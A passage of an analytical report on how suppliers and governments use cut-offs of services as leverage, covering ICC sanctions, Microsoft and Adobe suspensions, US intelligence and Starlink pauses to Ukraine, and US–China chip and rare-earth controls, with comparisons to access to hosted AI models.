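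The cut-off from technology may be much less complete than the announcement suggested. Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026) reports that on the same day, the US Treasury issued a licence with no end date that lets American IT companies keep supplying, developing and maintaining business software for the court. Sputnik is Russian state media and a poor authority on this subject, but it was relaying a report in the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, which also had a comment from the State Department. If the report is right, the United States chose to let the court keep its software. It may have wanted to protect American companies' sales, or their reputation among other foreign customers. The licence also leaves the court's software supply dependent on permission that Washington can withdraw.

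Banking appears to be the court's more dangerous weakness. ABN AMRO, the Dutch bank that handles the staff's salaries, may close the court's accounts when the six months end in April 2027. Dirk Gotink, a member of the European Parliament, told EenVandaag that the court should move its account to the Dutch central bank or the European Central Bank. A central bank doesn't have to weigh American profits against keeping one customer. Gotink warned that if the court doesn't move its account, it might be unable to pay to protect witnesses who now live under false identities.

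### Whether the court changed its decisions

The court's judges have not done what the United States wants. In July 2025, with several colleagues already under sanctions, they rejected Israel's request to withdraw the warrants. The United States sanctioned Guillou about a month later, and he stayed in his job. He is one of three judges in the trial of former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte, which was due to open on 30 November 2026. The court also issued warrants for two Taliban leaders in July 2025 and convicted a Sudanese militia leader of war crimes that October. The May 2025 headline that sanctions had "halted" the court's work was therefore too strong.

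None of those other cases went against the United States, though, and decisions not to act are much harder to detect. Press reports in 2025 said that Karim Khan's office had prepared requests for warrants against two more Israeli ministers, Itamar Ben-Gvir and Bezalel Smotrich. No such warrants became public that year. Fear of sanctions could explain that, but so could Khan's absence. He had gone on leave in May during an inquiry into alleged misconduct, which he denied. The court can also keep requests and warrants secret.

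An earlier case is at least as suggestive. In 2020 the first Trump administration sanctioned Khan's predecessor, Fatou Bensouda, over an investigation in Afghanistan that covered American forces. President Biden lifted the sanctions in April 2021. That September, Khan announced that he would focus on the Taliban and Islamic State and give lower priority to the rest of the investigation, including the part on American forces. He said that his office had limited resources and that these two groups' crimes were the gravest. His decision was roughly what the US government wanted, but the sanctions had already ended, and his reasons may well have been sincere.

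There is strong evidence that the sanctions hurt individual officials, and fairly good evidence that they hurt the institution, which has lost partners and at least one supplier and has spent a year on contingency plans. This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of losing cloud services, because the sanctions also hit banking and travel. Nobody has shown that the sanctions changed a judgment or a warrant, but outsiders such as ProcoliX, Human Rights Watch and the funders clearly changed their decisions.

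A court has more reason to resist than most customers. If it dropped a warrant to keep its email and bank accounts, it would give up most of its purpose, so complying would harm it almost as much as the worst the sanctions can do. Its judges have also said publicly that they won't be swayed, which makes giving in more embarrassing. A company that could satisfy Washington by dropping one contract would face an easier choice. So did the human rights groups, which could stop helping the court and continue their other work.

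### Adobe, Nayara Energy and an Israeli intelligence unit

On 7 October 2019 Adobe, which makes Photoshop, said it would close every account in Venezuela, citing an order Trump had signed against the Venezuelan government in August. Users had until 28 October to download their files. Adobe first said the order prevented it from giving refunds, then reversed that position. On the day of the deadline it announced that the US government had granted it a licence to continue, so the planned closure never took full effect.

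The order probably didn't require a closure on this scale. It blocked dealings with the Venezuelan government, and the Treasury had said it didn't ban business with ordinary Venezuelans. But the order defined the government broadly enough to include state companies and people acting for them, and Adobe probably couldn't tell which designers worked for a ministry. Anthropic later had the same difficulty determining nationality, and also cut off everyone's access.

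On 18 July 2025, the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company 49% owned by Russia's Rosneft. Four days later, Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara, which said it had received no warning. Staff lost access to Outlook and Teams, and Nayara said it couldn't reach its own data, although it had paid for its licences in full. It moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider, and took Microsoft to the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services on 30 July, after eight days, and the case ended.

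Nayara pointed out that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft has subsidiaries and staff in Europe who must obey EU sanctions, which may explain its caution, but the quick restoration suggests that it had some choice. An Indian customer of an American company had lost service because of EU sanctions, so the supplier's home government isn't always the only one that matters. The refinery kept running, although Nayara cut output that summer. Shipping problems caused by the sanctions explain the cut better than the loss of email does.

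On 25 September 2025 Microsoft announced that it had enforced its own terms, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians, by disabling some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The previous month, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call had reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft reviewed its business records but not the stored material, and found evidence that supported parts of the report. It hasn't announced that it has restored the services.

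The newspaper reports had effectively given the unit seven weeks' notice. According to the Guardian's sources, the unit moved the recordings out of Microsoft's European data centres within days of the first report and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. An Israeli official said the withdrawal did not harm the military's operations. Other Israeli customers and the ministry's cybersecurity services were unaffected. Outsiders can't judge exactly what Microsoft stopped because it hasn't released its outside law firm's findings, a complaint made in Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud*.

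Microsoft demanded nothing of Nayara, nor did Adobe of its Venezuelan users. Microsoft did want the Israeli unit to stop using its cloud for one purpose, but the unit apparently did so only by moving the work elsewhere. The licence in Adobe's case and Nayara's lawsuit came quickly enough to limit the damage. Legion LegalTech's suit over Fable 5 did not, perhaps because it challenged the American government, whereas Nayara only had to persuade a company.

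### The Nimbus contract

Israel had tried to prevent its other suppliers from withdrawing services in this way. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply the Israeli government, including the military, with cloud services. A finance ministry lawyer said at the time that the companies couldn't shut down the services or refuse them to particular government bodies. In October 2025 the Guardian and its two partners reported that the contract bars the companies from suspending or restricting Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaks their normal terms of service, and that they would face financial penalties for doing so. Microsoft had also bid for the contract, but sources told the Guardian that refusing some of Israel's demands had hurt its chances.

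If the reports are accurate, Google or Amazon would have broken its contract by doing what Microsoft did in September. A large customer can get terms that prevent this while suppliers are still competing for its business. Most organisations accept the standard terms, and Nayara lost its email even though its licences were fully paid.

American sanctions orders of the kind Trump used against the ICC apply "notwithstanding any contract" signed earlier. The law that authorises them also protects a company from liability in American courts for obeying in good faith, and provides for up to twenty years in prison for someone who wilfully disobeys. An Israeli court could perhaps still award damages against the companies' property in Israel. That possibility might make the companies lobby the American government harder for a licence, but few executives would risk prison to avoid a contract penalty.

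Nimbus required the companies to build data centres inside Israel, which gives the country some further protection because the government could physically prevent anyone from removing the machines. The government has never had to run them without the companies' software updates and engineers, so it is unclear how long it could do so.

Another reported term suggests that Israel understood the limits of its contract. If a foreign court or government makes the companies hand over Israeli data and forbids them to say so, they are to alert Israel through a coded payment. The amount in shekels corresponds to that country's telephone code, so 1,000 shekels would mean the United States. Both companies deny evading their legal obligations. If the arrangement exists, Israel evidently expected the companies to obey such orders, since it would not need an alert if they could refuse.

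## The suspension of American intelligence to Ukraine in March 2025

In early March 2025, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, which had been fighting a full-scale Russian invasion since 2022. Within about a week, Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal. It seems to have given in to the pressure, whereas American sanctions did not make the judges in The Hague withdraw a warrant. Ukraine mainly lost satellite data and warnings of attack, and AI models played little part. Still, the United States withdrew a service, said what would restore it and then got roughly what it wanted. That full sequence did not occur in the Fable 5 and Microsoft cases.

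It is hard to tell how much the intelligence pause influenced Ukraine, because the United States also stopped sending weapons that week, and Ukraine had begun to give way before anyone announced the pause.

### Eleven days from the quarrel to the agreement

On 28 February President Volodymyr Zelensky came to the White House to sign an agreement on developing Ukraine's minerals. He and President Trump argued in front of television cameras, and he left without signing. Trump paused military aid on 3 March. *Trump pauses U.S. military aid to Ukraine* (Madhani, Miller and Mascaro, 2025) describes the pause as pressure on Zelensky to end the war quickly.

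On 5 March officials confirmed that the United States had paused intelligence sharing too, but they didn't say when the pause had begun or exactly what it covered, according to the Daily Herald. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Trump administration pauses flow of intelligence to Ukraine* (2025) cites an American official who said that military targeting information had stopped. A Ukrainian official told Sky News that the pause affected all intelligence (Bruton, 2025, *CIA director says US has paused intelligence-sharing with Ukraine*). John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, set a vague condition for ending both pauses, saying they would "go away" once Zelensky was clearly committed to peace.

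By 7 March Ukraine had also lost a large supply of commercial satellite images from GEGD, a portal through which an American intelligence agency gives more than 55 partner countries access to images bought by the US government. DW (2025) reported that the satellite company Maxar, which hosts the portal, had blocked Ukraine. Maxar replied that the government had made the decision and that nothing had changed for its other customer programmes, according to Breaking Defense's *NGA suspends Ukraine's access to commercial satellite imagery* (2025).

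Ukraine could therefore still buy pictures directly from Maxar or its competitors. The US government can stop American companies from photographing an area, a power called shutter control, but industry sources told Breaking Defense that it had never used this power to block foreign sales. A Copilot user who lost Fable 5 could not get the model another way, because that order covered every route to it.

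American and Ukrainian delegations met in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, on 11 March, the first high-level meeting since the freeze, according to Michigan Public (2025). The United States agreed that day to lift both pauses. *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) reported that Ukrainian users began to regain access to the imagery on 12 March.

### What Ukraine gave up at Jeddah

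Ukraine said it was ready to accept an immediate 30-day ceasefire, which both sides could agree to extend. The *Joint Statement of Ukrainian and American delegations following their meeting in Jeddah* (2025), on the Ukrainian president's website, makes this conditional on Russia accepting and observing the ceasefire at the same time. The two presidents also agreed to conclude the minerals deal as soon as possible. The statement contains no Ukrainian concession on territory or the size of its army, and no American security guarantee, although Zelensky had long wanted one before any ceasefire.

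Ukraine had already offered much of this. On 4 March, after Trump had stopped the weapons but before officials confirmed the intelligence pause, Zelensky called the White House meeting regrettable and said he would sign the minerals deal at any time. He also proposed a prisoner exchange and a truce in the air and at sea, if Russia would do the same. The American and Ukrainian national security advisers spoke the next day, and both sides said the talks were going well, according to GBH's *U.S. suspends intelligence sharing with Ukraine* (2025). *Trump Administration Also Pauses Flow of Intelligence to Ukraine* (2025) reported that American officials were suggesting the suspension might be short.

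Between 4 and 11 March, Ukraine's main change of position was to accept a truce on the ground, where most of the fighting was, as well as in the air and at sea. This was a real concession, but it would bind Ukraine only if Russia also agreed. Russia did not: President Vladimir Putin set conditions on 13 March, and five days later he offered only to pause attacks on energy infrastructure. Ukraine therefore regained American intelligence and weapons by promising a truce it never had to observe. OSW (2025), a research institute in Warsaw, called the Jeddah proposal a tactical success for Kyiv.

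### Effects at the front and European substitutes

An unnamed Ukrainian officer told Time magazine that hundreds of Ukrainians had died because of the pause. That is one man's estimate, and it is hard to tell how much the pause affected the fighting that week. Ukraine lost the most ground in Kursk, a Russian border region it had partly occupied since August 2024, and Russia announced the recapture of the main town, Sudzha, on 13 March. Losing American data probably made the defence harder, since Ukraine used it to aim long-range rockets and follow Russian movements. But Russian drones had been attacking the only good supply road for weeks, and Ukraine might have lost the town anyway.

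Europe could fill some of the gap. France's defence minister said on 6 March that his country was sharing its own intelligence with Ukraine, and the Finnish company ICEYE had been supplying Ukraine with radar images, which can be taken through cloud, since 2022. The Financial Times reported that Washington had forbidden its allies to pass on American intelligence. Officials told the paper that some allies were likely to pass it on anyway, but not the time-sensitive material needed to hit moving targets.

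France's president, Emmanuel Macron, said in January 2026 that his country now supplied two-thirds of Ukraine's intelligence. Even if he was right, Ukraine still depended on the United States for some of the rest. In October of that year, Zelensky said Ukraine worked with dozens of countries on intelligence but got data on Russian ballistic missile launches only from the United States, according to the Ukrainian news site h.ua. A customer can replace most of a service by volume and still depend completely on the supplier for the part it needs most.

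### Which threat worked

A summary from Carleton University concludes that the episode shows how far intelligence support "can be used as leverage". The dates suggest this, but they can't show which kind of pressure mattered, because the United States applied several at once and removed them together.

There may be no single answer to how much each threat contributed to the concession. Suppose that accepting the ceasefire would do Ukraine 6 units of harm, losing intelligence 4 and losing weapons 5, and that the United States is sure to carry out its threats. Neither threat is enough alone, but together they are, because their combined harm of 9 exceeds 6. Removing either one would have prevented the concession, so an analyst could credit all of it to intelligence or all of it to weapons. If accepting would do only 3 units of harm, either threat is enough alone, and adding the other changes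 nothing.

The Jeddah terms required little of Ukraine, which makes the second version more plausible. Zelensky's statement of 4 March also supports that version, because the publicly announced penalty at the time was the loss of weapons. He may already have known about the intelligence suspension, however, since officials never said when it began. European leaders were also urging him to repair relations with Trump, and Britain's national security adviser reportedly went to Kyiv the weekend before Jeddah to help prepare Ukraine's position.

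Ukraine suffered more that week from the pause in intelligence than from the pause in weapons deliveries. It had stocks of shells and missiles, so a week without deliveries probably changed little at the front, but a missile warning is useless if it arrives an hour late. A long halt in weapons deliveries would have been at least as frightening, especially if it included interceptors for the American Patriot system, Ukraine's main defence against ballistic missiles. The intelligence pause may only have made Ukraine accept sooner the terms it would have accepted anyway to get its weapons back. That is a smaller effect than the Carleton summary implies, though a quick acceptance was part of what Trump wanted.

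### Starlink before 2026

Ukraine's army also depends on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. In September 2022 Ukraine sent sea drones guided over Starlink towards the Russian fleet in occupied Crimea, but they lost their connection. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk said that he had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near the coast. Isaacson later said that coverage there had never been on and that Musk had refused a Ukrainian request to extend it. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war, and that American sanctions on Crimea forbade service there without government approval. In July 2025 Reuters reported that he had also ordered a shutdown over parts of southern Ukraine during a 2022 counteroffensive. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Musk did not publicly ask Ukraine for anything in return in either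 case.

In February 2025, after Zelensky turned down a first proposal on minerals, American officials raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's access to Starlink, three sources told Reuters (Global News, *U.S. threatened to cut Ukraine's Starlink access over minerals*). Keith Kellogg, Trump's envoy, warned Zelensky on 20 February of an imminent shutdown, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Reuters* (2025). Musk called the story false but offered no evidence, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Musk denies US threat to cut Starlink over Ukraine minerals deal*. On 9 March he wrote that Ukraine's front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off, then promised never to do so.

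Within a week of Kellogg's warning, Ukraine accepted a revised minerals agreement. But American negotiators had by then dropped a demand for $500 billion in revenue, and that concession may explain Ukraine's acceptance just as well as the warning does.

Estimates of how quickly Ukraine could replace Starlink varied a good deal. The European operator Eutelsat said it could match Starlink's coverage and response times in Europe and quickly equip "the most critical missions". It had about 600 satellites in low orbit, compared with Starlink's 7,000, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Reuters* (2025). Its chief executive told Bloomberg that it could match the roughly 40,000 Starlink terminals in Ukraine within a couple of months. A month later, Reuters reported that fewer than a thousand people or units in Ukraine were connected to Eutelsat. The EU's planned network, IRIS², was not due until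 about 2030.

### A second cut-off in October 2026

In a later dispute, American officials threatened to end both intelligence sharing and PURL, a scheme through which mainly NATO countries buy American weapons for Ukraine, according to two Ukrainian officials quoted in *US threatens to cut intel sharing with Ukraine* (Rushton, 2026). PURL had supplied $6.7 billion worth of weapons in its first year. The threat came after Trump declared an "energy ceasefire" on 11 October 2026, which surprised both Kyiv and Moscow. He had announced a deal to import Russian diesel and blamed Ukrainian strikes on Russian refineries for high fuel prices.

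Ukraine stopped striking refineries for three days. Russia kept attacking Ukrainian power stations, and on the nights of 12 and 13 October the Ukrainian air force couldn't raise the alarm in time for ballistic missiles because it had no American warning, according to NV's *Ukraine to resume refinery strikes after U.S. cuts intelligence sharing, Starlink* (2026). SpaceX then restricted Starshield, the military version of Starlink. On 15 October a Ukrainian drone attack set fire to a refinery in Ryazan. The Jerusalem Post's *Volodymyr Zelensky resumes attacks on Russian refineries after US withdraws intelligence* quoted Zelensky as saying, "We're done".

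SpaceX restricted Starshield by limiting how fast a terminal could move and still keep its connection, according to The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*. The limit would have made little difference to a soldier using a terminal in a trench, but units had to cancel missions because their drones needed a connection in flight. Earlier that year, Ukraine had welcomed a similar speed limit, which SpaceX used to stop Russian drones from using Starlink in flight.

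On 18 October Zelensky said that the United States had restored the intelligence. His office said the interruption lasted three days, but *US restores ballistic missile warnings to Ukraine* (Murdoch, 2026) describes a week of attacks without warning. Trump had denied that sharing ever stopped, according to KSL's *US resumes intelligence-sharing with Ukraine after pause, Zelenskiy says*. Full Starshield service returned on 24 October. Ukraine had started hitting refineries again before it got either service back, so the restoration doesn't seem to have been a reward for obedience. Ravid (2026) reports in *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says* that members of both American parties had criticised the restrictions. American envoys were also starting a new round of peace talks.

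The United States was again the supplier and Ukraine the customer, as in March 2025, but the new demand required Ukraine to give up much more. The Jeddah ceasefire would have bound Ukraine only if Russia observed it too, whereas in October Ukraine would have had to halt its strikes while Russia continued. Ukraine had also already lost the missile warnings while it was complying, so it had little reason to expect that further compliance would protect them. Zelensky said he could agree to halt the strikes if the United States supplied more Patriot interceptors. By this time direct American military aid had ended, so the United States had less to withhold, though it could still block sales.

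It was unclear whom Ukraine would have had to satisfy to get Starshield back. Musk said at first that the US government controlled the service and set its limits. *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning* (Zoria, 2026) reports that after the restrictions ended, he said SpaceX had "simply enforced" its terms and closed a gap that Ukrainian troops had used for drone strikes. *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Trump said he hadn't made the decision but that nobody should blame Musk, while Vice-President JD Vance hinted at coordination between them. Denials like these protect a supplier's reputation but weaken the threat, because the customer can't be sure what would end the restriction or who could end it.

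### What carries over to AI

Access to a hosted AI model can end as suddenly as an intelligence feed, and most countries have no domestic equivalent of the best models. Some users also need their model urgently. A security team that lost Mythos 5 during an attack would be in something like the position of a Ukrainian air defence crew without launch data. A software company would still have the code the model had already written, and could probably wait a week for access to return.

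Ukraine was at war, so it stood to lose far more from a cut-off than almost any AI customer would. The war also made some concessions more harmful, since halting strikes on Russian refineries would have spared an enemy that was still bombing Ukraine's power stations. An AI customer will usually have less to lose whether it resists or complies, so Ukraine's choices don't reliably show how a bank, for example, would respond to a threat from its model supplier.

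Ukraine also relied on one patron for several things it couldn't get elsewhere. The United States had provided the intelligence free, so Washington lost no sales by pausing it, and American officials could add the pause to the pressure over weapons and minerals. An AI company threatening a foreign ministry has only its own product to withhold. But the company's home government may also supply that ministry's country with chips, fighter jets and military protection. If that government threatened to withhold all of these along with the model in one negotiation, outsiders would again struggle to tell how much the model had mattered.

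## American chip controls and the different responses of China and the Emirates

The United States has refused to sell its best AI chips to China since October 2022. It agreed to sell them to the United Arab Emirates, but only after the leading Emirati AI company had given up many of its Chinese ties. China responded by making more of its own chips and by restricting minerals that American factories need, while the Emirates accepted the American terms. The two countries also faced different choices, since the Emirates could get chips by complying, while Washington has never publicly named a concession that would end the controls on China.

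### Who designs the chips, makes them and makes the tools

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that AI companies use to train and run large models, but it pays other companies to make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the processors. The fast memory beside each processor comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. A factory needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest circuits, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells them. American and Japanese firms make most of the machines for the other steps in chipmaking. A buyer that Nvidia turns away can try AMD or another American designer, but these companies obey the same government and mostly use the same Taiwanese factories.

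American dominance in advanced chips depends on foreign manufacturers and on single suppliers of equipment and materials in Asia and Europe, as Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* points out. Washington partly makes up for this dependence with the *foreign direct product rule*, under which it claims authority over some goods that foreign factories make with American technology or equipment. TSMC uses American tools, so it needs an American licence to make a restricted chip for a Chinese customer. Washington also relies on diplomacy. At American urging, the Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China.

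### Refusing new chips and disabling old ones

The controls stop new shipments, but chips already in Chinese data centres keep running. Nvidia can withhold repairs and software updates, but disabling an installed chip would require a built-in mechanism, such as firmware that stops working unless the manufacturer regularly renews a digital permit.

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking, and said American experts considered tracking and remote shutdown mature technologies. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches, and nobody has published evidence that they do. But a buyer can't easily inspect everything in a complex chip and its firmware, so relying on the denial means trusting both Nvidia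 and the American government, which can give it orders.

Congress has been debating location checks rather than shutdown. The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would make exporters verify that advanced chips haven't been smuggled to China. The version that a House committee approved in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a suitable mechanism, which could be software, firmware, hardware or "periodic" inspections (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). Rehman objects that smugglers who can predict an inspection can move the chips beforehand.

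The strictest option is for the chip to answer a signal, or ping, from a server in a known place. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so the chip can be no further away than

$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where *c* is the speed of light (about 300 kilometres per millisecond) and *t* is the time for the round trip. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometres. It could be in Malaysia but not in Beijing, which is about 4,500 kilometres away and couldn't reply in less than 30 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may just be congested.

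The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, that they could do the tracking, but they never put this in writing.

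A location check would let the United States detect that a chip had moved, but wouldn't stop the chip from running. The channel used for the check could also carry a shutdown command if the firmware supported it, which may be why Chinese officials mention tracking and shutdown together.

### The controls on China from 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted the sale of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment to China. The first rule covered chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data exchange and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. A year later BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the restrictions to those chips, and Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculated more slowly.

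From November 2023, Chinese-owned companies outside China also needed a licence. BIS had to repeat this in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* advised exporters not to rely on a customer's location, and gave Singapore, Malaysia and the Emirates as examples.

Under President Trump the policy changed direction repeatedly. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20, which stopped its sale. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much better H200, with 25% going to the government. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) carried this out in January by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case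 review.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targeted a different route, in which Chinese companies rent American chips in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores roughly 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H200s, a small cluster for a company training a leading model.

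The new rule also restricts the use of chips that are already installed. Data centres that were serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The United States can't switch these machines off, but it can refuse to sell their owner the next generation. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-owned buyers. A Malaysian firm may therefore find it easier to rent chips from an American cloud company than to buy its own, which would leave it more exposed to a cut-off.

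BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is odd because BIS is the agency responsible for it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned after reports of an affair with an alleged Chinese spy, and he returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied for him. While he was gone, Nvidia stopped shipping its Hopper chips, which include the H200, to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there under licence in the third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

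Congress may go further. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that three chip bills would probably join the defence bill that Congress passes every year. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed. The three are the Chip Security Act; the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment; and the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of these measures would pass at up to 65%.

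### Why China turned down some chips

When the United States allowed sales of the H20 chip to China to resume in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the country should sell China enough for Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". Lutnick intended to create influence through trade, while Hirschman thought that trade could also create such influence unintentionally.

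Chinese officials urged companies to avoid Nvidia's H20 chip, especially for government work. In September, the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told the largest technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. In November, Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding could no longer use foreign AI chips, and that some partly built ones had to remove any already installed. These orders deprived Chinese companies of useful computing power, but they also guaranteed customers for Huawei and other domestic chipmakers.

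The H200 was harder to refuse because it was much better. In January 2026 China let three of its largest technology companies buy it, according to Reuters reporting cited by the Washington Examiner, which described the decision as an attempt to balance the country's need for AI against its support for domestic chips. China therefore resisted selectively, refusing American chips that its own could more or less replace and buying some that they couldn't.

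### Rare earths and what each side gave up

China, for its part, could withhold rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Several of them go into the strong magnets in cars, missiles and industrial machines, and China refines nearly all of the heavier ones. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven of the metals and for magnets containing them, in retaliation for Trump's tariffs, not for the chip controls. Within weeks, Ford had to close a Chicago plant for a week because it couldn't get magnets.

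In late May the United States retaliated by restricting sales of chip-design software to China. The two governments settled in June. China agreed to approve more rare-earth exports, and the United States lifted the software restrictions in early July. Lutnick said that the deal on rare-earth magnets also included allowing sales of the H20 to resume, which the United States had restricted three months earlier as a security measure.

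A second round began on 29 September, when BIS extended its restrictions on listed foreign companies to any firm in which they held at least a 50% stake. This "affiliates rule" affected thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. On 9 October China extended its own controls to more rare earths and to the equipment for processing them. It also required licences for foreign-made products containing even trace amounts of Chinese material, as García-Herrero and Dutta explain in *Programmable Sovereignty* (2026). This requirement resembled the American foreign direct product rule, which China had long complained about. Some licence applications involving advanced chips would face individual review, so the controls could have reached the factories that supply Nvidia.

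Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. On 30 October, he and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea and agreed to a truce. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) and halved one of its tariffs. China suspended the October rare-earth controls for a year and agreed to buy American soybeans. It also paused the ban it had imposed in December 2024, in direct response to chip controls, on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

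Most of this only reversed steps the two sides had taken in the previous few weeks. China kept its April licensing system, and the United States kept its controls on the most advanced chips. But China had stopped a new American restriction by threatening to restrict supplies that American industry couldn't quickly replace. Few if any other targets of American technology controls have done so.

The threat didn't stop every new American control. In November 2026 China extended its pause on new rare-earth controls to 10 January, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). A week later the United States issued the rule on rented chips anyway. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures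 if Washington persisted, but on 24 November China also extended the pause on its gallium ban.

The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that China held back partly because Xi wants calm relations before a party congress in 2027 and because Beijing was waiting to see how strictly the United States enforced the rule. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that China keeps a "re-escalation switch" in case the next restriction goes further. China makes 99% of the world's raw gallium, so the threat is real, but each time China uses it, other countries have another reason to open their own mines and refineries.

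### The Dutch government and Nexperia

Cheap chips also mattered in the autumn of 2025. Nexperia, a Dutch company based in Nijmegen, makes diodes, transistors and other simple parts that sell for pennies, and carmakers use hundreds of them in each vehicle. Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, is a Chinese company that the United States had put on its trade blacklist in December 2024, so the affiliates rule would have applied to Nexperia as well.

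On 30 September, a day after that rule came out, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked a 1952 law that let him block Nexperia's decisions for a year. He said he feared that its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production out of Europe. A court in Amsterdam separately suspended Zhang and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under outside management. Court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Zhang would probably have to be replaced for Nexperia to escape American restrictions. Karremans denied acting under American pressure.

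On 4 October China banned exports of Nexperia's products. The company made most of its silicon wafers in Europe but sent about 70% of its output to the Chinese city of Dongguan for packaging, the last stage of production. Carmakers had little stock. Honda stopped work at a factory in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada, and Volkswagen warned of shortages.

After the truce between Trump and Xi, China began to exempt Nexperia parts for civilian use. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. He called this a show of goodwill after constructive talks, and said he was encouraged by the steps China had taken to restore supply. The decision gave China most of what it wanted from the government, although the court's measures stayed in place. The United States had also suspended its affiliates rule, which removed one danger to Nexperia, so it is hard to say how much the shortage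 influenced his decision.

The Netherlands had little leverage here, even though it is home to ASML. ASML's best machines were already off limits to China, and refusing to service the older ones would have hurt a leading Dutch company while the car factories were still waiting for diodes. China could do damage within days because carmakers kept so little in reserve, whereas a ban on new AI chips takes much longer to do harm.

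### How G42 chose the American side

G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirates' national security adviser and the president's brother. The company used Huawei equipment and had invested in Chinese firms, including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. It also wanted large numbers of Nvidia's chips, which required American licences from 2023.

In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it couldn't work with both sides. The next month the chairman of a House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on the company. In February 2024 G42 said it had sold its Chinese investments. (According to later press reports, Lunate, another Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoon oversees, took over G42's China fund, so the country's ties to China may have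 shrunk less than the company's.)

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to run its services on Microsoft's cloud, and the companies signed a security agreement negotiated with both governments. G42 had spent money and given up some independence, and in return it got an American partner whose lobbying would help with licences.

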